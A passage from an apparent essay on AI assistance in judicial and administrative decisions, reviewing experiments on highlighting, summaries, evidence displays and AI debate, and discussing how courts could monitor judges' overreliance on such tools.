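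Nielsen and colleagues ran the law experiment that paid most attention to the form of the AI's output, and it focused on speed. They gave 206 law students legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked them to find particular passages and judge the quality of each complaint. Some students saw AI highlighting, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and adding them to the highlighting made it less effective.

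Since the AI recommended no outcome, the experiment can't measure overreliance on a recommendation. It does show that two presentations of the same document can have quite different effects, so results for one type of assistant may not apply to another. It also doesn't show what happens when the highlighting misses something. The students might have gone faster by skipping the unmarked text, which would be a problem if that text contained the decisive sentence.

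Outside law, several experiments have compared showing people evidence on both sides with giving them a recommendation, with conflicting results. In the study by Le and colleagues, people sorted houses into price bands and made better decisions when they saw evidence for each possible answer instead of a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which apparently describes the same experiments, adds that overreliance fell and underreliance rose slightly. This is roughly what one would hope for from an argument assistant, since people who rely less on a system will also miss some of its good advice.

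Kornowicz could not reproduce the benefit. He divided his participants into five groups, which received no help, a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or buttons that revealed the evidence. No form of help that included evidence significantly improved estimates of strangers' incomes. His participants had to consider 20 personal characteristics instead of six features of a house, and those in the last group saw no evidence until they asked for it. Either difference might explain the result. In both studies the evidence consisted of the factors in a statistical model, which differ greatly from a legal argument that someone can answer.

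Debates between language models are a closer match. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only exploratory research. After recording a first answer, some participants read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers also ran every debate with the order of the speakers swapped. Other participants had a single adviser that argued for one answer.

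Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. With the single adviser it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is the best recent evidence that people benefit from seeing both sides. However, the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The gain within the debate group is more convincing than the difference between the groups.

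The other reason is that the researchers assigned the single adviser to argue for the right answer and the wrong answer equally often, so someone who always believed the adviser would have scored 50%. A real recommendation system is right far more often. If it were right in 90% of cases, a person who copied it every time would easily beat the readers of these debates. The experiment shows that debate can protect people from an unreliable adviser, but not that debate is better than a reliable one.

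Earlier results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AI, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing one adviser. The models of that time often repeated themselves and did little to answer their opponents, but current models are much better at answering them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate did better than a single adviser across several types of judge, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates.

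All these questions have right answers, so they are more like disputes about facts than about what a rule means. Most participants were not experts in the subject, and Raees and Papangelis report the same for 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. A judge knows the law better than these participants knew supersonic aircraft. She may get less from a debate because she can already think of the counterarguments, or more because she can tell which are sound.

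An experiment on legal decisions would not be hard to design. Officials could receive the same files with no assistance, with a recommendation and reasons, or with arguments on both sides, and the same model would write both kinds of assistance. Some files would have a clear answer and a planted error, so that researchers could count harmful switches. Others would come from split appeals, with the order of the arguments randomised. The experiment should also record how long each decision took, because an assistant that reduced overreliance but doubled the time per file would be little use to an agency with a backlog.

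### What a court could monitor

Once a tool is in everyday use, nobody records what the judge would have decided without it, so courts have to rely on indirect signals, most obviously how often judges overrule the system. A very low rate may mean that judges have stopped thinking, or that the system is nearly always right. A high rate may reflect careful review or prejudice, as the departures from Virginia's risk score suggest. In the example with 100 files, the judge and her colleague each kept their own answer in 35 of the 75 files where they disagreed with the system. If a court set a target rate, judges could meet it by overruling the system in cases where little was at stake.

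An argument assistant makes no recommendation that a judge could overrule, so a court would have to count something else, such as how often judges reject an argument or add their own. These counts would still miss much of the assistant's influence. In an essay published by Thomson Reuters, a judge describes a ruling as the product of dozens of small judgments, including which filing to read first, which facts deserve attention and which authorities are relevant. An assistant can affect all of these before the judge has formed a view to compare with its output.

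Time is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The law students with highlighted text worked faster without any measured loss, while Kornowicz's participants took longer with the evidence and did no better. A long session may also include time when the official was away with the file open. Only the extremes are informative. An official who approves a forty-page file after 12 seconds has not read it, but if she takes twenty minutes, a supervisor can't tell whether she weighed the arguments or struggled with the software.

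Courts could also compare the model's draft with the final ruling. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores such similarity measures for AI-assisted writing and notes that earlier research on overreliance mostly used multiple-choice questions. In legal drafts, the amount of changed text is a poor measure of whether the human decided. An official can reverse the outcome by deleting two letters from "inadmissible", or rewrite every sentence in her own style and keep the model's reasoning. Software that detects AI-written text has the same weakness, because it also flags a ruling that the judge reasoned out herself and then had the model polish. Changes to the outcome, the main reason or the list of precedents would reveal more, but someone would have to read the drafts to find them.

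Public confidence can't replace these measurements, because a court could satisfy the public with a review that changes nothing. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm were less fair than decisions by a person. The difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal.

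A better check would be to withhold the assistant at random. An agency that decides 10,000 benefit applications a year could process one in twenty without it, giving 500 files for comparison, enough to detect a shift of about six percentage points in the acceptance rate. Applicants in those 500 files would have little reason to object, because they would get the ordinary procedure. But the comparison can only show that the assistant changed outcomes. Someone would still have to read a sample of the files and talk to the officials who decided them to learn whether they had found better reasons or had just followed the assistant.
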